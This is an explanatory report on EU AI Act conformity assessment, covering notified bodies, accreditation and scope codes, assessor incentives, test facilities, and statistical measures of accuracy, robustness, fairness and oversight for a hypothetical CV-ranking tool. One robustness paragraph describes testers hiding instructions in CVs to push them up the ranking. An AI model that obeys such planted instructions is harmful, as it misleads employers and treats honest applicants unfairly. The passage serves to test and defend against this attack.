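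The authority then checks whether Kaltenhof meets the requirements of Article 31. The company must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, the provider's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in that system. Neither the company nor its managers and assessors may take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and they may not sell advice that could compromise their judgment. If Kaltenhof helps firms prepare for the AI Act for a fee, it will probably have to stop. It also needs liability insurance, secure computers and procedures for keeping clients' information confidential. It may subcontract some work, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of national authorities, notes that subcontractors must meet the same requirements and that the authority must know about them.

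Competence may be harder to show than independence. Kaltenhof must always have enough staff who understand the relevant types of AI, the data and the legal requirements, and it must know enough itself to judge its subcontractors' work. Most people who understand face recognition this well work for companies that make it. Kaltenhof can hire them, but it has to outbid their employers, and it should not let them assess software they helped write.

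Similar rules apply to the authority. It may not sell assessments or commercial advice, and the officials who examined Kaltenhof's application may not decide on it.

If Kaltenhof qualifies, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, hence the term "notified body". They have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, and two months if it rests on other documents. If no one objects, Kaltenhof can start work. Under *Article 35*, the Commission gives it an identification number and adds it to a public list of notified bodies and the activities each may carry out. If Kaltenhof later falls short, the authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, and the Commission can investigate when it has reason to doubt a body's competence.

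### What the accreditation standards demand

An accreditation body examines an applicant against the international standard for the kind of work the applicant does. Four of these standards are relevant to AI.

| Standard | For | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Evaluate the product against set requirements; leave the decision to someone who did not do the evaluation |
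| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Audit the organisation in two stages, return at least once a year, and recertify it every three years |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examine an item and judge whether it conforms, using inspectors with the experience to make that judgment |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Use valid methods and calibrated equipment; know how uncertain the results are |

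The AI Act does not specify a standard for notified bodies that follow Annex VII. The accreditation network European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) prefers ISO/IEC 17065, because Annex VII involves "more than just a QMS audit". The notified body also assesses the technical documentation, which EA counts as product certification. Jacobs and colleagues agree with this reasoning. EA's preference is not binding, but it gives national accreditation bodies a common starting point.

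None of the other standards would cover the whole task. A body accredited only under ISO/IEC 17021-1 could find out whether the Lyon firm has a sound procedure for testing its software, but not whether the software works. An inspection body could assess the software but lacks the competence to assess quality management. Kaltenhof's laboratory may already hold an ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for its work on locks. This would help it measure how often the software confuses two people, but a laboratory's accreditation does not qualify it to decide whether that error rate is acceptable.

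The network makes an exception for some products, such as certain boats and radio equipment, whose manufacturers can choose a procedure based on quality assurance alone. For these products, it prefers ISO/IEC 17021-1 but adds that auditors must know enough about the product to make professional judgments. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the requirements for assessors are well suited to AI, although they criticize some of the procedures that assessors must follow.

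That conclusion seems right about the range of skills required, but the standards, which also cover bicycle helmet certifiers, barely specify how much a body needs to know about AI. An accreditation body normally checks a certifier's competence by sending experts to watch it work. Certifiers have done hardly any work on high-risk AI yet, and the accreditation body has to recruit its experts from the same small group as Kaltenhof and the Lyon firm. The first accreditations will therefore depend more on CVs and written procedures than later ones will.

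### The scope codes in Annex XIV

Each notified body's designation has a scope, because a body with expertise in toys may have none in medical devices. Annex XIV, which the AI Omnibus added to the AI Act, lists the 22 codes that applicants and authorities use to define this scope, divided into three groups.

| Group | Codes | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| AIP | 0102 to 0112 | Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, one code per law |
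| AIB | 0201 to 0203 | Remote biometric identification; biometric categorisation; emotion recognition |
| AIH | 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert systems, search and optimisation |
| AIH | 0201 to 0205 | Machine learning on structured data, signals and audio, text, or images and video; systems that learn from their environment |
| AIH | 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose AI models |
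| AIH | 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

The AIP and AIB codes describe what a system is for, and the AIH codes describe the technology inside it. For the Lyon firm's software, Kaltenhof needs AIB 0201 for remote identification and AIH 0204 for images and video. To assess software that reads shoppers' emotions from their voices, it would need two other codes, AIB 0203 and AIH 0202. The product codes start at 0102 because 0101 would have been machinery, which the Omnibus moved to Section B. No code covers recruitment, so no body can be designated to assess tools like Brenmark's.

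The codes for newer technology are less clear. Agentic AI means systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, for example by operating other software. Many agents fall under AIH 0301 because they run on a large language model, which is a general-purpose AI model. But AIH 0401, which covers only technologies that no other code covers, explicitly includes agentic AI. The annex does not resolve which code applies. A cautious authority would require both codes for an agent that controls a medical device, and a less cautious one might accept either.

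An applicant for AIH 0401 must also show that it understands emerging technologies in general. Kaltenhof can show that it understands image recognition by testing some image recognition systems, but it cannot show a general understanding of emerging technologies. An authority that grants this code based on one kind of agent would also be approving the body for technologies that nobody has invented yet. The Commission can add, withdraw or move codes through delegated acts, and a separate code for agents would make sense.

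### Bodies that already assess other products

Most of the work for notified bodies under the AI Act will probably concern products such as medical devices, whose assessors are already designated under another law. Under the Omnibus, a body can submit a single application and undergo one assessment for the AI Act and a product law, but only where the product law provides for this. Bodies can use this procedure whether they are applying under both laws at the same time or already hold the product designation. A body designated under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act, and the new designation covers all of them.

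Until then, the notified body that assesses the mammography software may be able to rely on its medical designation, but it must apply under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

The law is unclear about what happens after that date. According to the recitals, the transitional right lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire in late January 2028. On this reading, the right would help manufacturers who want an early assessment but end about six months before anyone is obliged to have one, because the rules for AI in regulated products apply only from 2 August 2028. A body that applied on the last day would have to stop assessing AI until the authority decided on its application.

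Article 43(3), however, sets a deadline only for applying and does not state that the right ends then. On this reading, a body that applies in time may continue while it waits. This seems the better reading, because recitals cannot override an article and because it would avoid a gap in the busiest months. A manufacturer would still be wise to ask its notified body when the body plans to apply.

### How many authorities and assessors there are

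Member states had to designate their notifying and market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that, a week before the deadline, 21 of the 27 had not submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced their choice of authorities. It gives several reasons, including that French ministries reportedly struggled to agree on who should have which powers and that Luxembourg's bill was still before parliament.

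By 17 June 2026, an unofficial count by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, listed nine member states with both kinds of authority in place: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another twelve had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities. The remaining six, including Austria and Belgium, had designated neither. On its undated page *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, the European Commission promises a list of national contact points "in due time" and warns that it may start infringement proceedings against states that missed the deadline.

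Germany's implementing law has since taken effect, on 29 July 2026, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). The institute lists a Danish law that named the authorities in 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor. Both accounts could be right if the 2025 law gave the authorities only some of the tasks.

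A missing notifying authority is a bigger problem for assessors than for providers. A Belgian provider can hire a notified body from any member state, but a Belgian testing company that wants to assess face recognition has no authority to apply to. The Omnibus provides a way to avoid this problem for regulated products. Where the single application is available, the authority that already designates bodies under the product law also handles designation under the AI Act, unless the state chooses another. Germany planned to use its existing authorities similarly, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* page.

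The Commission's public list is the official source for notified bodies, but it may stay very short for a while. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected designation procedures to begin no earlier than early 2027, once the EU and the member states had adopted the necessary implementing rules. Team-NB wrote this between the political deal on the Omnibus and its adoption. Since then the scope codes have become law and Germany has passed its act, so some countries may be able to start sooner.

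Team-NB is most concerned about the next steps, in which authorities must designate the bodies and the bodies must then assess every medical device with high-risk AI before 2 August 2028. The association complains that legislators left almost two years largely unused and then extended the deadline by only one year. It also expects assessments to take longer because harmonised standards are late. Without them, a notified body has to examine each manufacturer's own solution instead of checking it against a standard. Team-NB predicts bottlenecks towards the deadline and "a failed implementation of the AI Act for medical devices".

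Notified bodies have an interest in easier designation, so some of this is lobbying, but there is a precedent in the EU's current Medical Devices Regulation. It required every existing notified body to obtain a new designation, and too few did so in time. In 2023 the EU had to extend the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device. The same bodies will therefore be finishing that backlog when the AI assessments arrive.

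To speed up medical assessments, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) gives a notified body 30 days to review an application and sign a contract, 120 days to audit the quality management system, 90 days to verify the product, and 20 days to issue the certificate. The audit and product verification can run in parallel under one common procedure, for a total of about 170 days. But the clock stops while the body waits for answers from the manufacturer, up to four times in each of the two main stages. The limits may discourage notified bodies from leaving files untouched, but they do not increase the number of staff who understand AI.

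### The provider pays the assessor

Under the ordinary procedure, the Lyon firm chooses and pays its notified body, Kaltenhof. This gives Kaltenhof a commercial reason to be lenient, because a notified body known for refusing certification may lose clients. The independence rules in Article 31 do not remove this incentive. They prohibit Kaltenhof from owning shares in the Lyon firm or advising it, but not from depending on its fees. The EU's general template for product laws also bars tying assessors' pay to the number or results of their assessments, but Article 31 does not repeat that rule.

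The best-known failure of a notified body involved breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer. PIP filled them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received them. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It never tested an implant or checked the business records, which could have shown what silicone PIP was buying. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

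In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable, until a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that it had been negligent.

The PIP case suggests that auditing a firm's paperwork cannot replace testing what the firm sells. It is often used to show that paid assessors look away, but it is weaker evidence for this because the company deliberately deceived its assessor and the law at the time required little of the assessor. Medical device law now requires unannounced audits. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits and allows further tests, but does not mention unannounced visits. This kind of deception is easier with software, because a dishonest provider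 would only have to submit a better version of the model than the one it sells, whereas PIP had to hide barrels of silicone before an inspection.

The best evidence about payment itself comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India. In the state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants have to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to change this system. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for the new rules and left the others under the old ones for comparison.

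Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could no longer choose their own. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, which damage the lungs. Independent measurements showed that the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so better auditors alone don't explain the difference. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average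 of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters reduced it most.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The AI Act contains few of them.

| Change in Gujarat | Ordinary procedure (Annex VII) | Procedure run by the AI Office (Article 75(1e)) |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | No, the provider chooses | No, but the Commission appears to choose |
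| Fixed fee from a central pool | No, the provider pays the body | No, the provider pays the body |
| Random repeat measurements | Not required | Not required |
| Extra pay for accuracy | No | No, but the Commission can withdraw the task for poor work |

The Act has other safeguards. Notifying authorities monitor notified bodies, accreditation bodies review them, and market surveillance authorities can test products on sale. A notified body that certifies a dangerous system may lose its designation and all the business that depends on it. But most of these checks cover how the body works, not whether its results are correct. A reviewer would see that Kaltenhof had documented its tests of the Lyon firm's software, but would have to repeat the tests to tell whether the reported error rate was correct.

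European notified bodies may well be more honest than the auditors in Gujarat. Many are large companies with a reputation to protect, and their clients may want a strict assessment because a faulty product could ruin them. The shortage of assessors may even help for a time, since a notified body with a full waiting list has little reason to fear losing a client. The temptation to be lenient will grow as more bodies enter the market and compete for work. The new rules on medical assessments could add to it. Notified bodies must publish how long they take and how their charges compare with their quotations, but not how often their conclusions prove wrong, so manufacturers will be able to compare them on speed and cost but not on accuracy.

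Random repeat measurements look like the easiest of the Gujarat reforms to copy, because providers could still choose their own assessors. An authority could pick one certificate in twenty at random and have another laboratory repeat the main tests. This would work for error rates, but less well for judgments about human oversight or acceptable risk, where a different answer does not show that the first assessor was lenient.

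### Where the testing takes place

Providers, notified bodies and authorities all need somewhere to test AI systems. A firm can run many tests on its own computers, but it needs an operating theatre to test a surgical robot and a field to test a harvesting robot.

Since 2023 the EU and its member states have funded Testing and Experimentation Facilities, networks of laboratories and test sites where developers can test AI under realistic conditions. The first four cover health care, manufacturing, agriculture and food, and smart cities, with a combined budget of more than €220 million over five years. The mammography firm could use the health facility to test its software on images from hospitals it has never worked with. The facilities do not issue certificates under the AI Act, but according to recital 145 they can give technical and scientific support to notified bodies as well as providers.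 Using them may be cheaper for Kaltenhof than building its own test site. None of the four specialises in recruitment, so Brenmark would gain little from them.

Article 84 requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures", a different kind of facility that works for the authorities. These structures test products when a market surveillance authority or the Commission asks, develop new test methods and give independent advice. They would be well suited to random repeat measurements, if an authority ordered any. They matter even more for systems under internal control, since no outsider will have tested those before sale. For example, a small authority that suspects Brenmark's tool of marking down older applicants may have nobody who can check, and could send the tool to one of these structures.

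A regulatory sandbox is a programme, not necessarily a place, in which a provider develops and tests its AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The two agree on a plan beforehand, and at the end the provider receives a report on what it did and learned. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take the report positively into account, though it does not replace the conformity assessment. A provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act while it takes part.

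Each member state must have a sandbox, alone or with others, by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original date. The AI Office may set up another for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller firms. The timing is tight but workable for Brenmark, since a sandbox that opened in August 2027 would leave it more than six months before its launch. Brenmark could ask for the authority's view on a four-point gap between older and younger applicants before it has to decide alone. This is probably the closest thing to an outside opinion that the Act offers it. But an authority that has helped to shape a product may later be slow to find fault with it.

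A provider can also test a high-risk system in real conditions without joining a sandbox. Under Article 60, it must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority for approval and register the test, which can run for up to six months and be extended once for the same length. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The Act originally allowed such testing only for Annex III systems. The Omnibus extended it to products in Section A of Annex I, and lets member states create similar schemes for cars, machines and other products in Section B.

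Such a test could show Brenmark how recruiters behave with the ranking in front of them and fifty applicants waiting, which no laboratory can show. But requiring consent distorts the sample, because applicants who distrust automated ranking are more likely to refuse. If many of them are over 55, Brenmark will have the least data on the group it most needs to test.

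## Measuring accuracy, robustness, fairness and transparency

Brenmark can test its tool on old applications or in a trial with real recruiters, and both produce numbers. Statistics can establish how strongly those numbers support a conclusion, and sometimes that two desirable results cannot occur together. But the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and an "acceptable" residual risk. For each property, better measurement eventually stops helping, and someone has to judge whether the result is good enough.

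### Accuracy

In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of correct outputs. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain that the AI Act uses the word more broadly, to mean how well a system does the job it was designed for. The provider therefore has to choose its own measures and justify them in the technical documentation. The paper's example is a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that software that always answered "no cancer" could reach a similar score across the whole population.

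Brenmark has the same problem. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 are suitable. Precision is the share of shortlisted people who are suitable, and recall is the share of suitable people who reach the shortlist.

| Version of the tool | Shortlisted | Suitable people among them | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone | 0 | 0 | 90% | None | 0% |
| Narrow | 100 | 70 | 94% | 70% | 70% |
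| Broad | 250 | 90 | 83% | 36% | 90% |

The broad version is less accurate than a tool that rejects everyone, but it overlooks only 10 good candidates, while the narrow version overlooks 30. An employer with little time for interviews may prefer the narrow version, while a suitable applicant would prefer the broad one. Brenmark could weight the errors, for example by counting one overlooked candidate as much as five wasted interviews. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that any such weighting requires assuming the two harms are comparable, which is controversial when one of them is a patient's death.

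Recall is also hard to measure in recruitment because employers never find out how rejected applicants would have performed. Brenmark could ask experienced recruiters to assess a random sample of low-scoring CVs without seeing the scores. This would uncover some overlooked candidates, but it would measure agreement with those recruiters, not suitability for the job.

### How much a test can prove

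Suppose the tool misjudges 10 of the 200 applicants over 55 in the test data. The error rate is 5%, but a different 200 applicants would probably have given a different figure. A 95% confidence interval allows for this chance variation, using a method that captures the true rate in roughly 95 of every 100 such tests. Here the interval runs from about 2.7% to 9%. With 100 errors among 2,000 applicants, the rate would still be 5%, but the interval would narrow to between 4.1% and 6%.

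Article 15 does not specify whether the estimated error rate or the upper end of its interval must be within the limit. If Brenmark set a limit of 6% before testing, its estimate of 5% would pass, but the upper end of the interval would be well above the limit. Requiring the upper end to pass would protect applicants better. However, Brenmark would then need more than 2,000 older applicants in its test set to pass with an observed error rate of 5%, and a firm of forty people may not have data on that many. Judging by the estimate alone would let a provider pass by chance, especially when the group tested is small.

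For systems that must almost never fail, the best possible test result is no failures. If a system fails with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1-p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

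Showing a very low failure rate by testing alone takes an impractical number of tests. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite a limit of one failure per billion operating hours for flight controls. A tester relying on sampling alone would need three billion tests without a failure to show a failure rate of one in a billion, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). Failure-free tests also do little to distinguish between two low failure rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a rate of 1 in 1,000 with one of 1 in 2,000. After 520 tests without a failure, the odds that the system has the higher rate fall by less than a quarter.

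Testers need far fewer tests if they can prove part of a system correct, which is the approach in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, but the proof is difficult to obtain. Suppose a proof covers all but one in a million of the inputs the system will receive. To stay below one failure in a billion overall, the system then has to fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the remaining inputs, and 3,000 tests on those without a failure would be enough.

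All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. If Brenmark made 30,000 test CVs by changing the names on 300 originals, it would have closer to 300 independent tests. It should also avoid splitting one person's applications between the training and test data, since the tool might then do well by recognising people from the training data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe the same problem with several skin images from one patient.

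The calculations also assume that the test data resemble real use. Kaur lists this as one of three conditions for drawing conclusions from a test, along with a large enough sample and evidence that the system has not merely learned to pass. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) warns that the test cases firms often already have may not follow the distribution of real operating conditions. A bound of 1 in 10,000 based on CVs from 2024 holds for applicants like those of 2024. If most applicants in 2028 use chatbots to write their CVs, the bound may no longer apply, however many clean tests Brenmark has run.

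### Robustness

A system is robust if its performance stays stable when its inputs change. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that this definition means little until the assessor specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. The paper compares two studies of medical image recognition. In one, researchers tested software that looked for kidney cancer in tissue samples against six methods of crafting misleading images. In the other, researchers trained software to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital, then tested it on American ones. Software that passed either test could still have failed the other.

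The X-ray researchers were testing for distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. The usual measure is the drop in performance. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, assessed their own software for an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expression. It recognised the right emotion in 68% of test images. Accuracy stayed above 66% when they darkened the images, added noise or covered part of the face, but fell to 55% when they blurred the images. They accepted this drop because whoever runs the installation can keep the camera in focus, but it would be harder to accept in software for people's own phones.

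Adversarial tests measure how often deliberate attempts to mislead the system succeed. Suppose Brenmark's testers add hidden instructions to 200 low-ranked CVs and 30 of them move into the top ten. The attack works in 15% of cases, but that figure is only a lower limit on the tool's weakness, because an applicant may write a more effective text than the testers did. The rule of three does not help here because it assumes that inputs arrive at random, whereas applicants who learn of a trick that works will all use it.

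### Formal guarantees

For some systems, a mathematical proof can replace sampling. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) describes the most common kind, a proof of local robustness, which establishes that no input within a set distance of a given input would change the network's answer. Unlike an adversarial test, such a proof also rules out attacks within that distance that nobody has thought of.

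In a yearly competition, researchers compare software for finding these proofs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for image classifiers trained to make proofs possible. Each pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 255, and the distance is the number of steps by which every pixel may change. An image counts towards certified accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and the software can prove that no permitted change would change the classification.

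| Image collection | Permitted change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 step | 41.2% | 27.8% |

A change of two steps is barely visible, yet the network's accuracy falls by 17.5 percentage points when proof is required. Protecting against larger changes also lowers ordinary accuracy, which is 26 points lower for the network trained to withstand eight steps. In about 5% of 60,000 attempts, including some on wider versions of these networks, the software found neither a proof nor a counterexample within 1,000 seconds.

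Each proof covers only one image and its near neighbours. In another of the competition's tasks, on cameras on indoor robots, the permitted movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) adds that the proofs apply to the network as a mathematical object, and that the deployed network may behave differently because its hardware rounds numbers.

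Brenmark can expect little from these methods. The competition's sentence-classification task uses a network with about 4,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while modern language models have billions. Distance is also a poor guide to meaning in a CV, since adding the word "not" is a tiny change that can reverse a sentence. Formal methods are more useful for small control systems. Some of the competition's tasks involve controllers with two to six inputs, where a proof can cover every state within the set limits. A notified body could reasonably demand such a proof for a simple safety component in a lift.

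### Fairness

A small difference in average scores can hide a much larger difference in who gets interviewed, depending on how far down the list recruiters read. In Brenmark's hypothetical case, older applicants score four points lower on average than equally qualified younger applicants, on a scale of 100. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 10% of the younger applicants score high enough for an interview, only about 4.6% of the older applicants will.

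For this reason, most fairness measures compare decisions and not scores. These are the most common:

- Demographic parity: the tool shortlists the same share of each group.
- Predictive parity: the same share of the shortlisted people in each group is suitable. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), another name for precision.
- Equal error rates: the tool shortlists the same share of each group's unsuitable people, the false positive rate (FPR), and overlooks the same share of its suitable people, the false negative rate (FNR).

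Each of these seems a reasonable thing to demand, but a tool can rarely satisfy them all. Take a group of N applicants, of whom a share p is suitable. The tool shortlists (1-FNR) × p × N suitable people. For each of them, the shortlist also contains (1-PPV)/PPV unsuitable people. Dividing the number of unsuitable people on the shortlist by the number of all unsuitable applicants, (1-p) × N, gives a formula that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017:

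FPR = [p/(1-p)] × [(1-PPV)/PPV] × (1-FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose Brenmark's records class 50% of younger applicants and 20% of those over 55 as suitable, and the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both groups.

| | Younger applicants | Applicants over 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
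| Suitable, according to the records | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable and shortlisted | 100 | 40 |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An unsuitable younger applicant is four times as likely to get an interview as an unsuitable older one. Brenmark could raise the older group's false positive rate to 20% to match, but if the tool still found 160 suitable older applicants, it would also shortlist 160 unsuitable ones, and the group's PPV would drop to 50%. Recruiters might soon distrust older candidates on the list. If Brenmark instead lowered the younger group's rate to 5% and kept that group's PPV at 80%, the tool would miss 80% of the suitable younger applicants. Better engineering can reduce these conflicts, but as long as the base rates differ, the only tools that avoid them entirely are those that never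 shortlist an unsuitable person or never shortlist a suitable one.

The base rates are doubtful because they come from past hiring decisions. Suppose that 500 of the older applicants were suitable and recruiters wrongly turned down 300 of them. A tool that shortlists 200 older applicants must then reject at least 300 of the 500, a false negative rate of at least 60%. Brenmark's test would still show 20%, because the test data contain the same mistake as the training data. The fairness measures that depend on knowing who is suitable are therefore least reliable where past discrimination was worst. Demographic parity does not depend on these records, but it also ignores any real differences in suitability.

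Small groups make the measurement even harder. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a test set can represent women and Black people correctly but contain too few Black women to show how the system treats them. If Brenmark's test data include ten disabled applicants over 55 and the tool misjudges none of them, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%. Testing many groups, on the other hand, raises the risk of false alarms. In 20 independent comparisons at the 95% level, the chance of at least one is 64%, so a provider that finds a gap can plausibly blame chance.

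Autischer and colleagues show how much still depends on judgment after the measurements are made. Their emotion recognition software was 3.6 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, and 7.9 points more accurate for the racial group with the best results than for the one with the worst. They judged both gaps acceptable. For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was 45.6%, compared with more than 68% for younger people. They could not find more training data, and older people were not the installation's main audience, so they left this gap as it was and concluded that the system met the fairness criteria they used. They also wrote that the gap would have to be addressed before the system was put to other uses. Their openness is commendable, but they built the system, chose the limits and decided that it passed, as internal control also allows Brenmark to do.

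### What EU non-discrimination law would choose

EU law does not prescribe a fairness measure. Directive 2000/78/EC, which prohibits age discrimination in employment, also covers indirect discrimination. This occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of a certain age at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A rejected applicant would start by comparing outcomes. In the example, the tool shortlists 50% of younger applicants and 20% of those over 55, and a court could well require the employer to justify this difference. This comparison resembles a test of demographic parity, but unequal shares alone do not establish discrimination, because the employer can still justify the practice.

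In the second step, the employer would have to show that the ranking is a suitable way to find good staff and that a less harmful way would not work. An equal PPV would help the employer, because it suggests that shortlisted applicants from both groups are equally likely to be good staff. The applicant could reply that the records behind the PPV are biased, or that another tool finds equally good people while disadvantaging older applicants less. A high false negative rate among older applicants would support her case. Under the law, all three measures would therefore probably count as evidence, but none would be decisive.

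The Court of Justice has not set a figure for how large a disadvantage must be. US enforcement agencies use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's, and in the example it is only two-fifths. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that European judges' reasoning depends too much on context to be turned into a fixed test. To inform judges, they propose a statistic that compares groups among people who are alike in legitimate respects, such as applicants for the same job with the same licence.

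Brenmark could equalise the shortlists by giving older applicants a lower cut-off, but treating people differently because of their age is direct discrimination unless a specific justification applies. The Court held in *Kalanke* (1995), a sex discrimination case, that employers could not give women automatic priority over equally qualified men. It seems safer for Brenmark to correct its data and remove features, such as unbroken employment, that disadvantage a group without predicting job performance.

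### Explanations

Transparency has no agreed unit. A common approach uses software to estimate how much each fact in a CV contributed to the score. Suppose Brenmark's tool adds 20 points if an applicant has either a degree or five years' experience, and an applicant has both. One method removes each fact in turn and measures the change in score. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other still earns the points, so each fact gets 0 points. Another method, Shapley values, adds the facts in every possible order and averages each fact's contribution, which gives each 10 points.

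Both calculations are correct, but a recruiter would conclude from one that neither fact mattered and from the other that both did. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that common methods often disagree on real models and that data scientists have no principled way of choosing between them. A provider could therefore choose a method that suits it. For example, if the tool relied on graduation year, which reveals age, Brenmark could pick the method that makes that year look least important.

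Testers can measure how faithful an explanation is to the model. If a short list of reasons predicts the tool's decision for 90 of 100 CVs, its fidelity is 90%, and for the other ten it points the recruiter to a decision the tool did not make. A faithful explanation can still be useless to the reader. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for checking conformity with the Act, including whether the recruiter who oversees the system can understand the documentation on accuracy.

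A provider can simply say that deployers are able to interpret its system's output, or it can test whether they are. Brenmark might ask 50 recruiters what a score of 80 means. If 40 answer correctly, the success rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret the output, but it does not specify how many of them must succeed or whether Brenmark may rely on the employer to train the rest.

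### Human oversight

Measuring human oversight requires counting both the system's errors that people correct and the correct outputs that they overturn, because the first count is misleading on its own. Suppose a recruitment tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Recruiters correct 30 of the wrong ones but overturn 45 of the 900 correct ones. The final decisions then contain 115 errors, 15 more than if the recruiters had accepted every recommendation.

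Experiments on recruitment give little reason to rely on human oversight to stop discrimination. In one published in 2025 by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness.

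Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington report a similar result in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They had 528 people choose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different racial groups at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The participants had no real vacancy to fill, so they may have taken less care than a recruiter would, but the professionals in the JRC experiment did no better.

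The results make sense because a recruiter is unlikely to notice this kind of error. Choosing the younger of two equally qualified candidates does not look like a mistake. The bias appears only across hundreds of decisions, and each recruiter sees a few dozen. If Brenmark tests oversight by planting an absurd ranking, such as a plumber at the top of a list for surgeons, recruiters will probably catch it, and the result will overstate how well they catch bias. A more useful test would plant a consistent disadvantage for older applicants and check whether anyone reports it.

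Any sensible standard would require a test of this kind. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief on what the standards should contain, calls for criteria for testing whether oversight measures work, with human participants where necessary. Article 14 itself mostly lists what the overseer must be able to do, so Brenmark can show that recruiters can override a score by demonstrating the button, even if its own trial shows that they hardly ever press it when they should.

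### Thresholds and combined scores

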